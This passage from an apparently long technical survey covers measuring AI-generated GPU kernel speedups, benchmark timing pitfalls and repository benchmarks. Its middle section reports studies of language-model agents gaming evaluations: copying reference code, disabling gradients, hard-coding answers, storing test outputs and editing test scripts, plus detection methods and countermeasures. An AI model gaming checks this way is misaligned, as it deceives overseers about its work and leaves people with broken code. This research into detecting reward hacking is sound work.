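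A few extreme kernels account for much of the speedup that the hidden tests removed. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged had a 374-fold speedup, which raises a geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 6%. If a correct ReLU kernel would have matched PyTorch's speed, this kernel accounts for more than a third of the drop in mean speedup from 1.37 to 1.17.

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks, which suggests that its typical kernel was about as fast as PyTorch or slightly faster, rather than modestly slower as they describe it. Large losses on other tasks pulled the average below 1. The 0.88 figure assumes that every generated kernel is used. An engineer could instead keep PyTorch wherever the new kernel is slower and get a net speedup.

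The result also depends on the number format. Zhang and colleagues asked for new kernels in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. With the same hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup was then 1.63 on chains of operations and 1.12 on complete networks. Zhang and colleagues explain that faster multiplication leaves memory traffic as a larger share of the running time, and merging operations reduces that traffic. This is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't fully explain their main example, where the speedup went from 0.21 in TF32 to 1.70 in BF16. By their estimate, multiplication takes about 0.4 of the baseline's 0.55 milliseconds in BF16, so merging alone could not give a speedup above about 1.38, even if it eliminated all the other work.

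The average speedup of correct kernels can also rise without any kernel improving. Tightening the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowered the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved correctly from 99% to 83%, but raised its average speedup from 0.90 to 1.25. The stricter test mostly rejected kernels that sum very many numbers, and those kernels tended to be slow.

Memory use also matters, not just speed. GPT-5.5's correct kernels increased peak memory use in 28% of cases, which could prevent a large model from fitting on the GPU.

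### Later results with agents

Agents that can test and revise their kernels do better in some studies. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 59 KernelBench tasks. An agent using GPT-5-mini averaged 0.40 times PyTorch's speed when it wrote low-level code. With the same number of attempts, it averaged 1.27 times when it used a compact language designed for the task, and 1.56 times when it also received estimates of how much improvement was still possible. GPT-5 reached 2.07 times with both aids. Both models are older than GPT-5.5, so good tools can evidently matter more than a newer model. Hari and colleagues also found that the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high without their checks for exploits.

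Other agents have roughly matched the baseline or fallen short of it. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote correct kernels for 87% of 210 operations, but they averaged 0.78 times the baseline's speed. Two agents built specifically for kernels averaged 0.97 and 1.02. *KernelOPT* (2026) reports median speedups of 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00 on KernelBench's three levels, although its best kernel reached 11.38. The paper counts a failed kernel as 1 in these medians, assuming the user would fall back on PyTorch.

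A library written by experts is a harder baseline. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) compares kernels with FlashInfer, a library for running language models. Two of the kernels that agents wrote without human guidance ran at 0.27 and 0.83 times FlashInfer's speed. Kernels that agents developed with human guidance were 1.35 to 13.25 times as fast as the ones they wrote without it.

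Agarwal and colleagues compared each kernel with the fastest of three PyTorch baselines. In September 2026 they reported that GPT-5.6 had beaten that baseline on 22 of 56 single operations, with a median speedup of 1.235 among those 22. These studies differ in their tasks, baselines and hardware, so their averages cannot be ranked, but they do show that language models can exceed the 0.88 from May.

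### What the timer measures

On small inputs, the launch delay can hide most of a real gain. Suppose launching takes 10 microseconds and the kernel itself takes 4. A new version that takes 2 is twice as fast, but the timer records 14 microseconds for the old version and 12 for the new one, a speedup of 1.17.

Waiting for the GPU to finish can also distort timings. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of GPU programming languages, describes this problem when timing one launch at a time. The computer sometimes took about 130 microseconds to detect that a kernel had finished, and this delay affected some programs more than others. It made the slowest runs of one program appear to take four times as long as they did. Timing several launches together and dividing by the number of launches reduces the error, and *KernelFoundry* (2026) does this for very fast kernels.

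The opposite mistake is to stop the timer without waiting for the kernel to finish. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists such synchronization errors among the faults that make kernels look fast.

Repeated runs can also leave the input in the GPU's cache, which speeds up the next run. In a real program, other kernels would often have replaced that data by then. *Xe-Forge* (2026) describes clearing a 256-megabyte buffer before every timed run to push the input out of the cache. A cleared cache is not always realistic either, since a kernel may start just after another has written its input.

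GPUs change their clock speed with load and temperature. During one session described in *What Irregularity Costs*, the clock rose from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. If a benchmark timed the baseline at the start of such a session and the candidate at the end, the candidate could seem up to 1.8 times as fast even if the code were identical. One solution is to alternate between the two programs, as *Warpline* (2026) does with the order baseline, candidate, candidate, baseline. If each run is a fixed amount faster than the one before, both programs benefit equally.

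Another solution is to lock the clock, as Lin and colleagues do in SOL-ExecBench. Locking makes measurements easier to repeat, but less like ordinary use. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that a profiler's default lock made the same kernels 1.82 to 1.84 times slower. The clock affects arithmetic more than main memory, so locking it might also change which of two kernels is faster.

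*KREX* (2026) reports that uncontrolled sharing of a GPU with other programs greatly inflates measured times, and that times for kernels shorter than a millisecond vary noticeably even when the kernels run alone.

Timing faults can hide real gains as well as create false ones. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own timing loop, which left the GPU idle between runs. The GPU's clock speed dropped, and they withdrew a speedup that later proved to be real.

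### Bias that repetition does not remove

Averaging many runs reduces random noise, but not an error that is the same in every run. In 2009 Todd Mytkowicz and colleagues showed that such errors can come from seemingly irrelevant details of an experiment, such as the total size of the environment variables (text settings that the operating system passes to every program) or the order in which the linker joins a program's files. Both affect where code and data sit in memory, and therefore how well the processor's cache and branch predictor work. The effect was large enough to change whether the compiler setting -O3 appeared to produce faster programs than -O2.

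Running each program a thousand times in one setup gives a precise but possibly wrong answer. Mytkowicz and colleagues recommended repeating the experiment in many randomly varied setups, which turns each setup's bias into noise that averaging can reduce.

In 2013 Charlie Curtsinger and Emery Berger presented Stabilizer, a tool that automatically keeps moving a program's code and data to new random positions while it runs. Across a standard set of benchmark programs, they could not distinguish the benefit of -O3 over -O2 from random noise. An improvement of half a percent, like those from learned register allocation, is small enough for memory layout to matter.

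Some benchmarks for language models have unreliable baselines. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) examines 1,538 tasks that each come with an ordinary solution and one labelled as faster. After 30 runs of each, only 94 of the "faster" solutions (6.1%) were significantly faster. Some of the other pairs may still differ in speed, because a test input can be too small to reveal a difference. But a benchmark with such inputs cannot reliably reward a language model for finding the faster solution.

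### Choosing the fastest of many

Picking the best of many noisy timings overstates the gain, as the best-of-*n* model predicts. Suppose 100 kernels are all as fast as the baseline, and timing errors have a standard deviation of 3%. On average, the winner will appear about 7.5% faster than the baseline, but timing it again gives an expected gain of zero.

The remedy is to select the fastest candidate using one set of timings and report its speedup from another set. When Agarwal and colleagues timed their kernels again, three claimed speedups disappeared.

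An agent that searches for many rounds must also avoid building on false improvements. In *Warpline*, a candidate replaces its parent only if it is faster by more than half the range of the parent's timings. If the parent's times run from 98 to 102 microseconds, with a median of 100, the candidate has to be more than 2% faster.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a statistical test of whether the candidate's timings tend to rank below the baseline's. It records a speedup of exactly 1 unless the difference would be unlikely to arise by chance. The threshold is lenient, so a program identical to the baseline would still earn a small speedup about one time in ten.

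Differences between runs of the same agent can be much larger than timing noise. In *KernelShift* (2026), timing the same code again changed the result by 0.2%, while repeating the agent's whole search changed a kernel's speedup by a median of 9.7%. Budanaz and colleagues ran one model 20 times on a single task and got speedups from 0.51x to 100x. They estimate that one run on each of 40 tasks is enough to detect a difference between two agents only if one agent's code is at least 1.3 to 2 times as fast as the other's.

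A 100x speedup from the best of 20 runs may be real, and an engineer who needs one fast program can use it. But it would be misleading as a description of the agent, because someone who runs the agent once might get a slower program.

### Distance from the hardware limit

A large speedup may only mean that the baseline was slow. Lin and colleagues therefore also compare each kernel with the hardware limit, which they call the speed of light (SOL). As in the earlier matrix example, the limit is the longer of the times needed for the arithmetic and for moving the data. The SOL score is

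$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}}{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}},$$

where $T_k$ is the candidate's running time, $T_b$ the baseline's and $T_{\text{SOL}}$ the hardware limit. If the limit is 50 microseconds, the baseline takes 100 and the candidate takes 75, then *S* = 1/(1 + 25/50) = 0.67. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.

Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (*r* = 0.10, on logarithmic scales) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit, so speedup is a poor guide to how much improvement remains possible. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

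It says more about how much of the gap the optimizer has closed, with a correlation of 0.81. For the SOL score this correlation was 0.98, which Lin and colleagues present as validation. But if the PyTorch reference is the baseline, as it was in this comparison, and *h* is the fraction of the gap closed, the score is simply

$$S = \frac{1}{2-h}.$$

The high correlation follows from the formula, so it is not evidence that the score is useful. Lin and colleagues also write that kernels with a speedup of 3 had closed anywhere from under 20% to over 80% of the gap. But by their definition, such a kernel must have closed more than two-thirds of the gap, because it saves two-thirds of the baseline time and the gap is smaller than the full baseline time.

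Their agents' solutions had a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap. Some of the remaining 37% may be unattainable, since a GPU often cannot sustain its peak rates. An unchanged kernel's score can also change, because Lin and colleagues plan to replace the baselines as better kernels appear. If the baseline in the example improved to 75 microseconds, the candidate's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.5.

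### Amdahl's law and the rest of the program

Speeding up one part of a program helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. This is Amdahl's law. If operation *i* takes a share $s_i$ of the running time and a new kernel has speedup $\sigma_i$, the share of total time saved is

$$\sum_i s_i\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

Speeding up an operation by a factor of 1.235 saves 0.6% of total runtime if the operation takes 3% of that time, and 7.6% if it takes 40%. Agarwal and colleagues give 9% for the second case, which doesn't follow from their formula. No kernel speedup can save more than the operation's share of the runtime.

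Agarwal and colleagues measured these shares by recording where seven real workloads spend their time. They classed matrix multiplication, attention and convolution as already optimal when an established library handles them. The addressable share consists of simpler operations, such as normalization, softmax and table lookups, that a generated kernel might improve.

| Workload | Already optimal | Addressable |
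|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in training | 64.4% | 16.1% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Recommender system, in training | 32.5% | 41.9% |
| Image classifier, in use | 36.8% | 46.1% |
| Image classifier, in training | 29.0% | 55.3% |
| Recommender system, in use | 37.4% | 58.2% |

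The addressable share was smaller in the larger language model, which spends more of its time on big matrix multiplications. This explanation is plausible, but two models are weak evidence of a general trend.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated realistic savings. On 12 new tasks based on recommender systems, GPT-5.6's kernels beat the baseline on 5, with a median speedup of 1.552. Applied to the 58.2% share, these figures give a saving of 8.6%. The same success rate and speedup give savings of 1.3% for the larger language model and 2.5% for the smaller one in use, but they come from recommender tasks. With the figures that Agarwal and colleagues first took from KernelBench (a 37% success rate and a speedup of 1.235), the savings for the language models would be only 0.6% and 1.2%.

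These are projections, and nobody put the kernels into the seven workloads to check them. The projection for recommenders also averages over outcomes that depend largely on a single lookup operation, which takes 37.4% of the recommender's time in use. A new kernel that made this operation 1.552 times as fast would save 13% by itself, but if the new kernel were slower, the engineer would keep the old one and most of the projected saving would disappear.

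### Optimizing whole repositories

GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency measure larger programs directly. Each benchmark gives an agent a complete software project to speed up and compares its edits with a human expert's patch. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked all 740 expert patches by running them three times on each of four types of cloud machine.

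| Benchmark | Expert patches | Faster than the original in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own standard in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

Passing all 12 runs is a demanding requirement. A patch with a 95% chance of passing each run independently would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. Most of GSO's patches are genuine improvements that sometimes miss its threshold of 1.2 times the original speed. SWE-Perf has a more basic problem. Its results varied between runs by about 1.4 percentage points, far more than its median improvement. (SWE-Perf counts only the part of an improvement that has statistical support, so its median is a cautious estimate.)

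The *SWE-Opt* benchmark (2026) counts an improvement only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs, both within one software container and across several.

The choice of average can matter as much as the timings. On the leaderboards of April 2026, GPT-5 ranked seventh of eight agents on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent matches the expert. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean, which weights very low values heavily. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the lowest possible value, 0.001, on one would score 0.33, whereas an arithmetic mean would give nearly 1. Chen and colleagues found that each agent's ten worst tasks, out of 498, carried between 58% and 83% of the weight in its score.

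Chen and colleagues also report that at least one of ten public submissions matched the expert on 384 (85%) of the 450 tasks with dependable patches. On GSO, the best single agent matched the expert on only 41% of all tasks. Someone who can run ten agents and measure the results may therefore do much better than the leaderboard scores.

Speedups can also carry over to other hardware. Budanaz and colleagues ran their agents' programs on a second machine with different processors. Excluding programs written for a specific device, 93% to 99% still gave correct answers. The speedups also ranked similarly on both machines, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84 in every programming language tested.

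### Measurements in production

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule for dividing Gemini's large matrix multiplications into blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory. They collected the matrix shapes that real users needed, gave half to the search and held out the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule had, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

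The 23% and 1% figures are consistent if the kernel took about 5.3% of the training time, since 5.3% × (1 − 1/1.23) is about 1%. Both are accurate, but only the 1% figure measures what Google saved. That saving is still well worth having on a training run that costs many millions of dollars.

This result also casts some doubt on Agarwal and colleagues' classification. The kernel performs matrix multiplication, which they treat as already optimal in NVIDIA's libraries. Google's chips and software differ from NVIDIA's, so NVIDIA's libraries may have less room for improvement. But if a generated kernel made those multiplications even 5% faster, the larger language model would run in about 4% less time, several times the saving estimated from its addressable operations.

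Performance measurements in production need a comparison group as much as benchmarks do. Workloads change from week to week, so a company that measures before and after a release may mistake the effect of a change in demand for an effect of the new code. It can avoid this by running the old and new versions at the same time on similar machines with similar traffic.

### A protocol for a credible speedup claim

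1. Use the fastest baseline that a practitioner could readily turn on, and state its software version, settings and number format.
2. Check the candidate's answers on inputs that the optimizer never saw, with an error limit that suits the size of the answers.
3. Time the baseline against itself. The result should be close to 1, and its spread shows how small a gain the setup can detect.
4. Wait for all GPU work to finish, clear the cache, alternate between the two programs and record the clock speed. For gains of a few percent, vary the memory layout as well.
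5. Choose the winner with one set of timings and report a fresh set. State how many candidates and how many complete runs of the agent it took to find it.
6. Publish the result for every task, including failures and slowdowns, and state how the average treats them.
7. Compare the time with the hardware limit, and investigate any kernel that appears to beat it.
8. Put the new code into the program that will use it, and report the change in that program's total running time.

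## Controlled experiments: what makes gaming more or less common

Re-measuring can show that a speedup was false, but finding out what led the optimizer to it requires controlled experiments. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR by the group behind SpecBench, reports a set of these on language-model agents.

### Agents that edit code for 100 steps

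The agents worked on 43 GPU kernels from KernelBench and ten problems from ALE-Bench, which tests how well they can write heuristics for tasks such as packing and scheduling. At each step, an agent edited its program, ran the visible evaluation and used the score to decide what to build on. For kernels, the visible score was the speedup when the kernel ran on its own, and the hidden score was the training speed of a complete neural network that used it. For ALE-Bench problems, the visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

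Zhao and colleagues, who reprint the whole study in an appendix, counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not. They ran each model three times on every task:

| Model | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The model with the highest rate on kernels had the lowest rate on algorithms, so neither rate measures a general tendency to cheat. Across all the experiments, including those with the countermeasure described below, the rates were 73.8% for kernels and 46.8% for algorithms.

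These rates include correct kernels that run faster in isolation but don't speed up training, so they don't show that most of the kernels were evaluator exploits. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a minor operation saves very little training time, and timing noise could easily make that gain look like a slowdown. The study doesn't separate these correct kernels from those that better fit the label of exploit, such as kernels that gain speed by switching off the gradients that training needs.

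It does give good evidence about search length. The share of kernel tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The models, tasks and evaluator were the same, so the extra search probably explains the increase. True performance did not necessarily fall, because the difference would also grow if later steps found more isolated speedups without changing training speed.

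Zhao and colleagues then tested a countermeasure called retrospection, in which the agent reviews its past edits and scores and judges whether it has been exploiting the benchmark. Its answer goes into later prompts, but the evaluator stays the same.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
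| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for this, so it may be a fluke. Reviewing every new best score is a more sensible rule, and it reduced hacking on kernels by 19 points but increased it on algorithms by 21 points. One possible reason is that an agent can recognize disabled gradients by reading the code, but can't distinguish a heuristic that happens to suit a few test cases from any other heuristic. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only ten algorithm problems.

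### Longer programs and more visible tests

For SpecBench itself, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 larger tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often passed far fewer of the held-out ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

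One search for a C compiler shows how selection can make the result worse. The agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search ranked candidates by visible score, so it chose the table.

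Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for an SQL database but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed it on several tasks. An agent can learn from more tests what it has missed, but they don't help if it can't write the program.

Gaps between visible and held-out test scores also occur when people supervise the work. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In most of the failures, it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a large test suite that contained only valid programs.

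### Loopholes that Kevin's developers closed

In reinforcement learning, a loophole does more than spoil one result, because training makes the model more likely to use it again. *Kevin* describes how this happened when its developers trained models on 180 KernelBench tasks. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}.$$

A copy of the PyTorch reference is correct and has a speedup of 1, so it scored 1.3. A genuine kernel that ran at half PyTorch's speed scored 0.8. A copy therefore scored higher than any genuine kernel slower than PyTorch, and a small model trained early in the project often copied the reference.

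The training method made this worse. For each task the model wrote 16 kernels, and the strength with which training reinforced each one depended on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the kernel's score. If 15 kernels fail and the other is a copy, the copy gets an *A* of 3.87. Suppose instead that a stronger model writes seven genuine kernels that score 1.5, one copy that scores 1.3 and eight failures. The copy's *A* is then 0.76, less than the 1.03 for each genuine kernel. This is why the developers switched from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 32 billion.

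The larger model still found loopholes, so they also changed the environment:

| Loophole | Change |
|---|---|
| Copy the PyTorch reference | No reward for code that uses PyTorch's neural-network functions |
| Merge the easy operations and leave the expensive one to PyTorch | The same rule |
| Fall back on PyTorch if the new kernel fails | No reward for code containing "try" or "except" |
| Inherit the reference's code | No reward for code containing "pass" |
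| Leave part of the output unwritten, so that memory from the reference fills it | Run the candidate before the reference |

The finished model, Kevin, wrote a correct kernel for 82% of unseen tasks, up from 56% for its base model, and its average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10. The developers made several changes and did not report hacking rates before and after, so nobody can tell how much each one helped. Some of the rules also give no reward for choices that are often sensible, such as leaving a convolution to a well-tuned library and merging the operations around it that need little compute.

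The developers also tried rewarding kernels for compiling or running, even if their answers were wrong. This intermediate reward was meant to guide training, but the model exploited it as another proxy, concentrating on kernels that compiled.

### Held-out tests and language-model judges

Defences also depend on recognizing gaming. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with visible tests and a test script that the agents could edit. They compared three ways of detecting gaming: using held-out tests (30% of each problem's tests, up to ten), checking for edits to the test files, and asking language models to judge the final programs. They then reviewed the submissions that these methods flagged.

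Outright hacking was rare on the 145 problems with clear requirements. Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4) hard-coded answers three times and Codex (using GPT-5) once, while Gemini CLI (using Gemini 2.5 Pro) edited the test script once. Only two of these five submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, which is the pattern held-out tests are meant to catch. Two other hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests, and Gemini CLI's program was correct despite the edited script.

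The same pattern also appeared in four honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. But held-out tests were more useful for deciding whether to use a program than these counts suggest. On the clear problems, no incorrect program that relied on hard-coded answers passed the held-out tests. The tests were less effective against partial solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs correctly and prints 0 for large ones. Claude Code submitted 30 solutions of this general kind, and three passed every test.

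On clear problems, the GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hack, and the GPT-4.1 judge made no errors. But they had only about four real hacks to find, because this comparison covered just Codex and Claude Code. A judge that missed half of all hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also reviewed few of the unflagged programs, so a hack that every method missed would probably have counted as honest. Gabor and colleagues add that other researchers found judges considerably less reliable on larger software projects.

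Faulty tests had a much larger effect on hacking. On nine problems, the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. In one problem, any pair of numbers that meets a condition should pass, but one test case accepts only (20250126, 1). Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 clear problems. Nine is a small sample, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, agents plausibly game more when honest work can't pass. An engineer can prevent this by checking that a known good solution passes every test.

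### Instructions not to cheat

Telling an agent not to cheat is easy and helps somewhat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Language-model judges classed 57.1% of the submissions as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by 6.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 9.5.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which five models played Wordle and two other puzzles, and could hack them by finding the hidden solution or using a bug. Some prompts gave only the rules, others asked the model to follow them, and the strictest explicitly banned hacking. Every model hacked less as the prompts became stricter, but the effect was smaller than the researchers had expected.

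A modest reduction in the exploit rate does little to protect a search that keeps only its highest-scoring candidate. For example, halving the 8% rate in the SOL-ExecBench experiments would only lower the chance that a batch of 20 contains an exploit from 81% to 56%.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests the opposite approach, called inoculation prompting, on two small models. The training prompt points the model to the loophole, and the developers remove that text when training ends. Both models used the loophole nearly 100% of the time during training and almost never afterwards. This could help a team that wants a trustworthy final model, but not an engineer who wants to use the programs found during training, since nearly all of those would be exploits.

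### Misspecified rewards and abrupt failures

Earlier experiments used simpler optimizers, whose ability was easier to vary. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement-learning agents in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each environment and nine faulty proxies in total. The largest neural network they trained was 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the environment.

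For five of the nine proxies, larger networks ended up with a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the fall was abrupt. One of the four involved cars joining a motorway, where the true goal was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Beyond a certain size, the networks stopped those cars on the slip road. If 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average speed is 28.5, which is higher than if all 20 moved at 27, even though the stopped car never arrives.

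Other measures of ability besides network size also mattered. Longer training eventually lowered the true reward in Riverraid, finer control of acceleration lowered it in the traffic simulation, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the pandemic simulation. Most of the proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, so a correlation check would not have ruled them out.

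Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, smaller network. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers chose the faults, so the rate of five out of nine doesn't measure how often real reward functions fail. Whether some of the cases count as failures also depends on how the true goal is defined. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network acted early and kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. It lost true reward because the true goal included a political penalty for restrictions imposed before any visible emergency, a penalty that a public-health official might readily accept.

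### Over-optimization curves

The same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how true performance changes as optimization continues. Their experiments, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimized a language model against each proxy. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and original language models, the true reward followed

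$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α reflects how quickly true reward rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β with a reward of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles the best attainable reward.

Best-of-*n* sampling approaches the peak slowly, because its KL divergence is only log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises *d* from 2.43 to 3.16. Gao and his co-workers chose their formula using results up to 1,000 samples and then tested its prediction at 60,000.

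Larger proxy models and more training data both led to higher true reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early, so it offered no advantage over stopping when the true reward peaked.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits useful optimization. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

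$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* the number of comparisons in the training data, σ the spread of true rewards and *p* the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this ceiling. More data raises it slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 24%.

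Aouad and colleagues' scaling law closely fitted experiments with three sizes of proxy model (R² of 97% to 99%). The formula levels off where Gao's curves fall, so it can be used to decide when to stop optimizing but not to estimate how much harm continuing would do. They also cite later findings that the rise and fall occurs in methods without a separate reward model, and that combining several reward models or scoring cautiously can reduce it.

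All these experiments scored text. Engineering surrogates are also learned proxies, and real timing followed a similar curve while PPAPlace refined a chip layout, but one example is not enough to show that the same formulas apply.

### Do stronger optimizers game more?

The effect of a stronger optimizer on gaming depends on whether "stronger" means more search or a more capable model. More search fairly consistently widens the gap between proxy and true performance, as it did in the 100-step kernel experiments and in Gao's curves. In SpecBench, the gap persisted throughout the search and grew in several settings.

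Evidence on whether more capable models game more is mixed. Pan's larger networks did worse on five proxies. Gao's team compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. In SpecBench, models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps. In EvilGenie, Anthropic's newer reasoning models hacked less than its older ones, but there was no clear trend across all developers.

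Exploits can make up a smaller share of a more capable model's passing programs because the model writes more genuine solutions. Suppose two models both write exploits 5% of the time, but one writes a genuine solution 5% of the time and the other 45%. Exploits make up half of the first model's passing programs and a tenth of the second's. This advantage disappears in a long search if exploits score higher than genuine solutions. With 100 candidates, either model has about a 99% chance of producing at least one exploit, and the search will then select an exploit.

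Language models can also read a description of the task, while Pan's networks learned only from the reward. A better language model may therefore be better both at working out what the engineer wants and at finding faults in the evaluator.

Some of the apparent improvement may come from how researchers measure gaming. Since SpecBench's agents passed nearly all the visible tests, the gap between visible and held-out pass rates is almost the same as the held-out failure rate. A weak model that writes buggy programs will therefore have a large gap even if it never games the tests. Gabor and colleagues also point out that on a fixed benchmark, hacking may seem to decline when it has only moved to harder tasks.

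In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a better optimizer gamed less, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. For eight days, an AI agent rewrote the code of a research agent and kept the versions that scored best on hidden data. The researchers later tested three versions on 38 combinations of a kernel and a neural network to train with it. The hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the final one. An agent that people had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%, so the final version hacked in only about three fewer cases than that agent.

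Nobody tested the rewrites separately, so the effect of each is uncertain. The final agent included a reminder in every code-writing prompt that the score would be computed on hidden data, and its search no longer always built on the highest-scoring program. A third change, a penalty for suspiciously high scores, never affected which program the agent chose. Selecting agents by hidden scores may also have favored those that game less. A second run that selected them by visible scores would test this.

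## Industrial plants: objectives and constraints for learned control

A learned controller runs equipment that is already in use. It reads the plant's sensors every few minutes, or thousands of times a second in a fusion experiment, and chooses settings such as a water temperature or a coil voltage. A model may overstate how much these choices save, but engineers can measure the actual savings with the plant's own meters if they have a fair baseline for comparison.

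### How engineers build a controller's reward

Engineers usually start with something they can measure in money or energy, then add terms for everything else they care about. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a heating network in a research factory. Two engines burn gas to produce heat and electricity, a boiler produces more heat, and a tank stores it. The operators want low costs, reliable heat, efficient use of fuel, little wear and low emissions. In outline, the controller's reward was

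$$r = -(\text{electricity} + \text{gas} + \text{maintenance}) - w_1\,\Delta T - w_2\,N - w_3\,M,$$

where $\Delta T$ is how far the water falls below its target temperature, $N$ the number of times a machine starts and $M$ a measure of engine runs that end too soon. (A further term penalized simulated runs that ended early.)

Only the first three terms have market prices, so engineers have to choose the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for the others, and each weight acts as a price. If the reward deducts €2 for an engine start that earns €5 in electricity revenue, the controller will start the engine at every opportunity, even if each start does €20 of damage.

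Plants also have limits that a controller should not violate to achieve savings. In production mode, for example, the temperature in the middle of the network's buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C.

### Penalties, average bounds and safety layers

A constrained objective separates the limits from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_{i,t}\Big] \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i,$$

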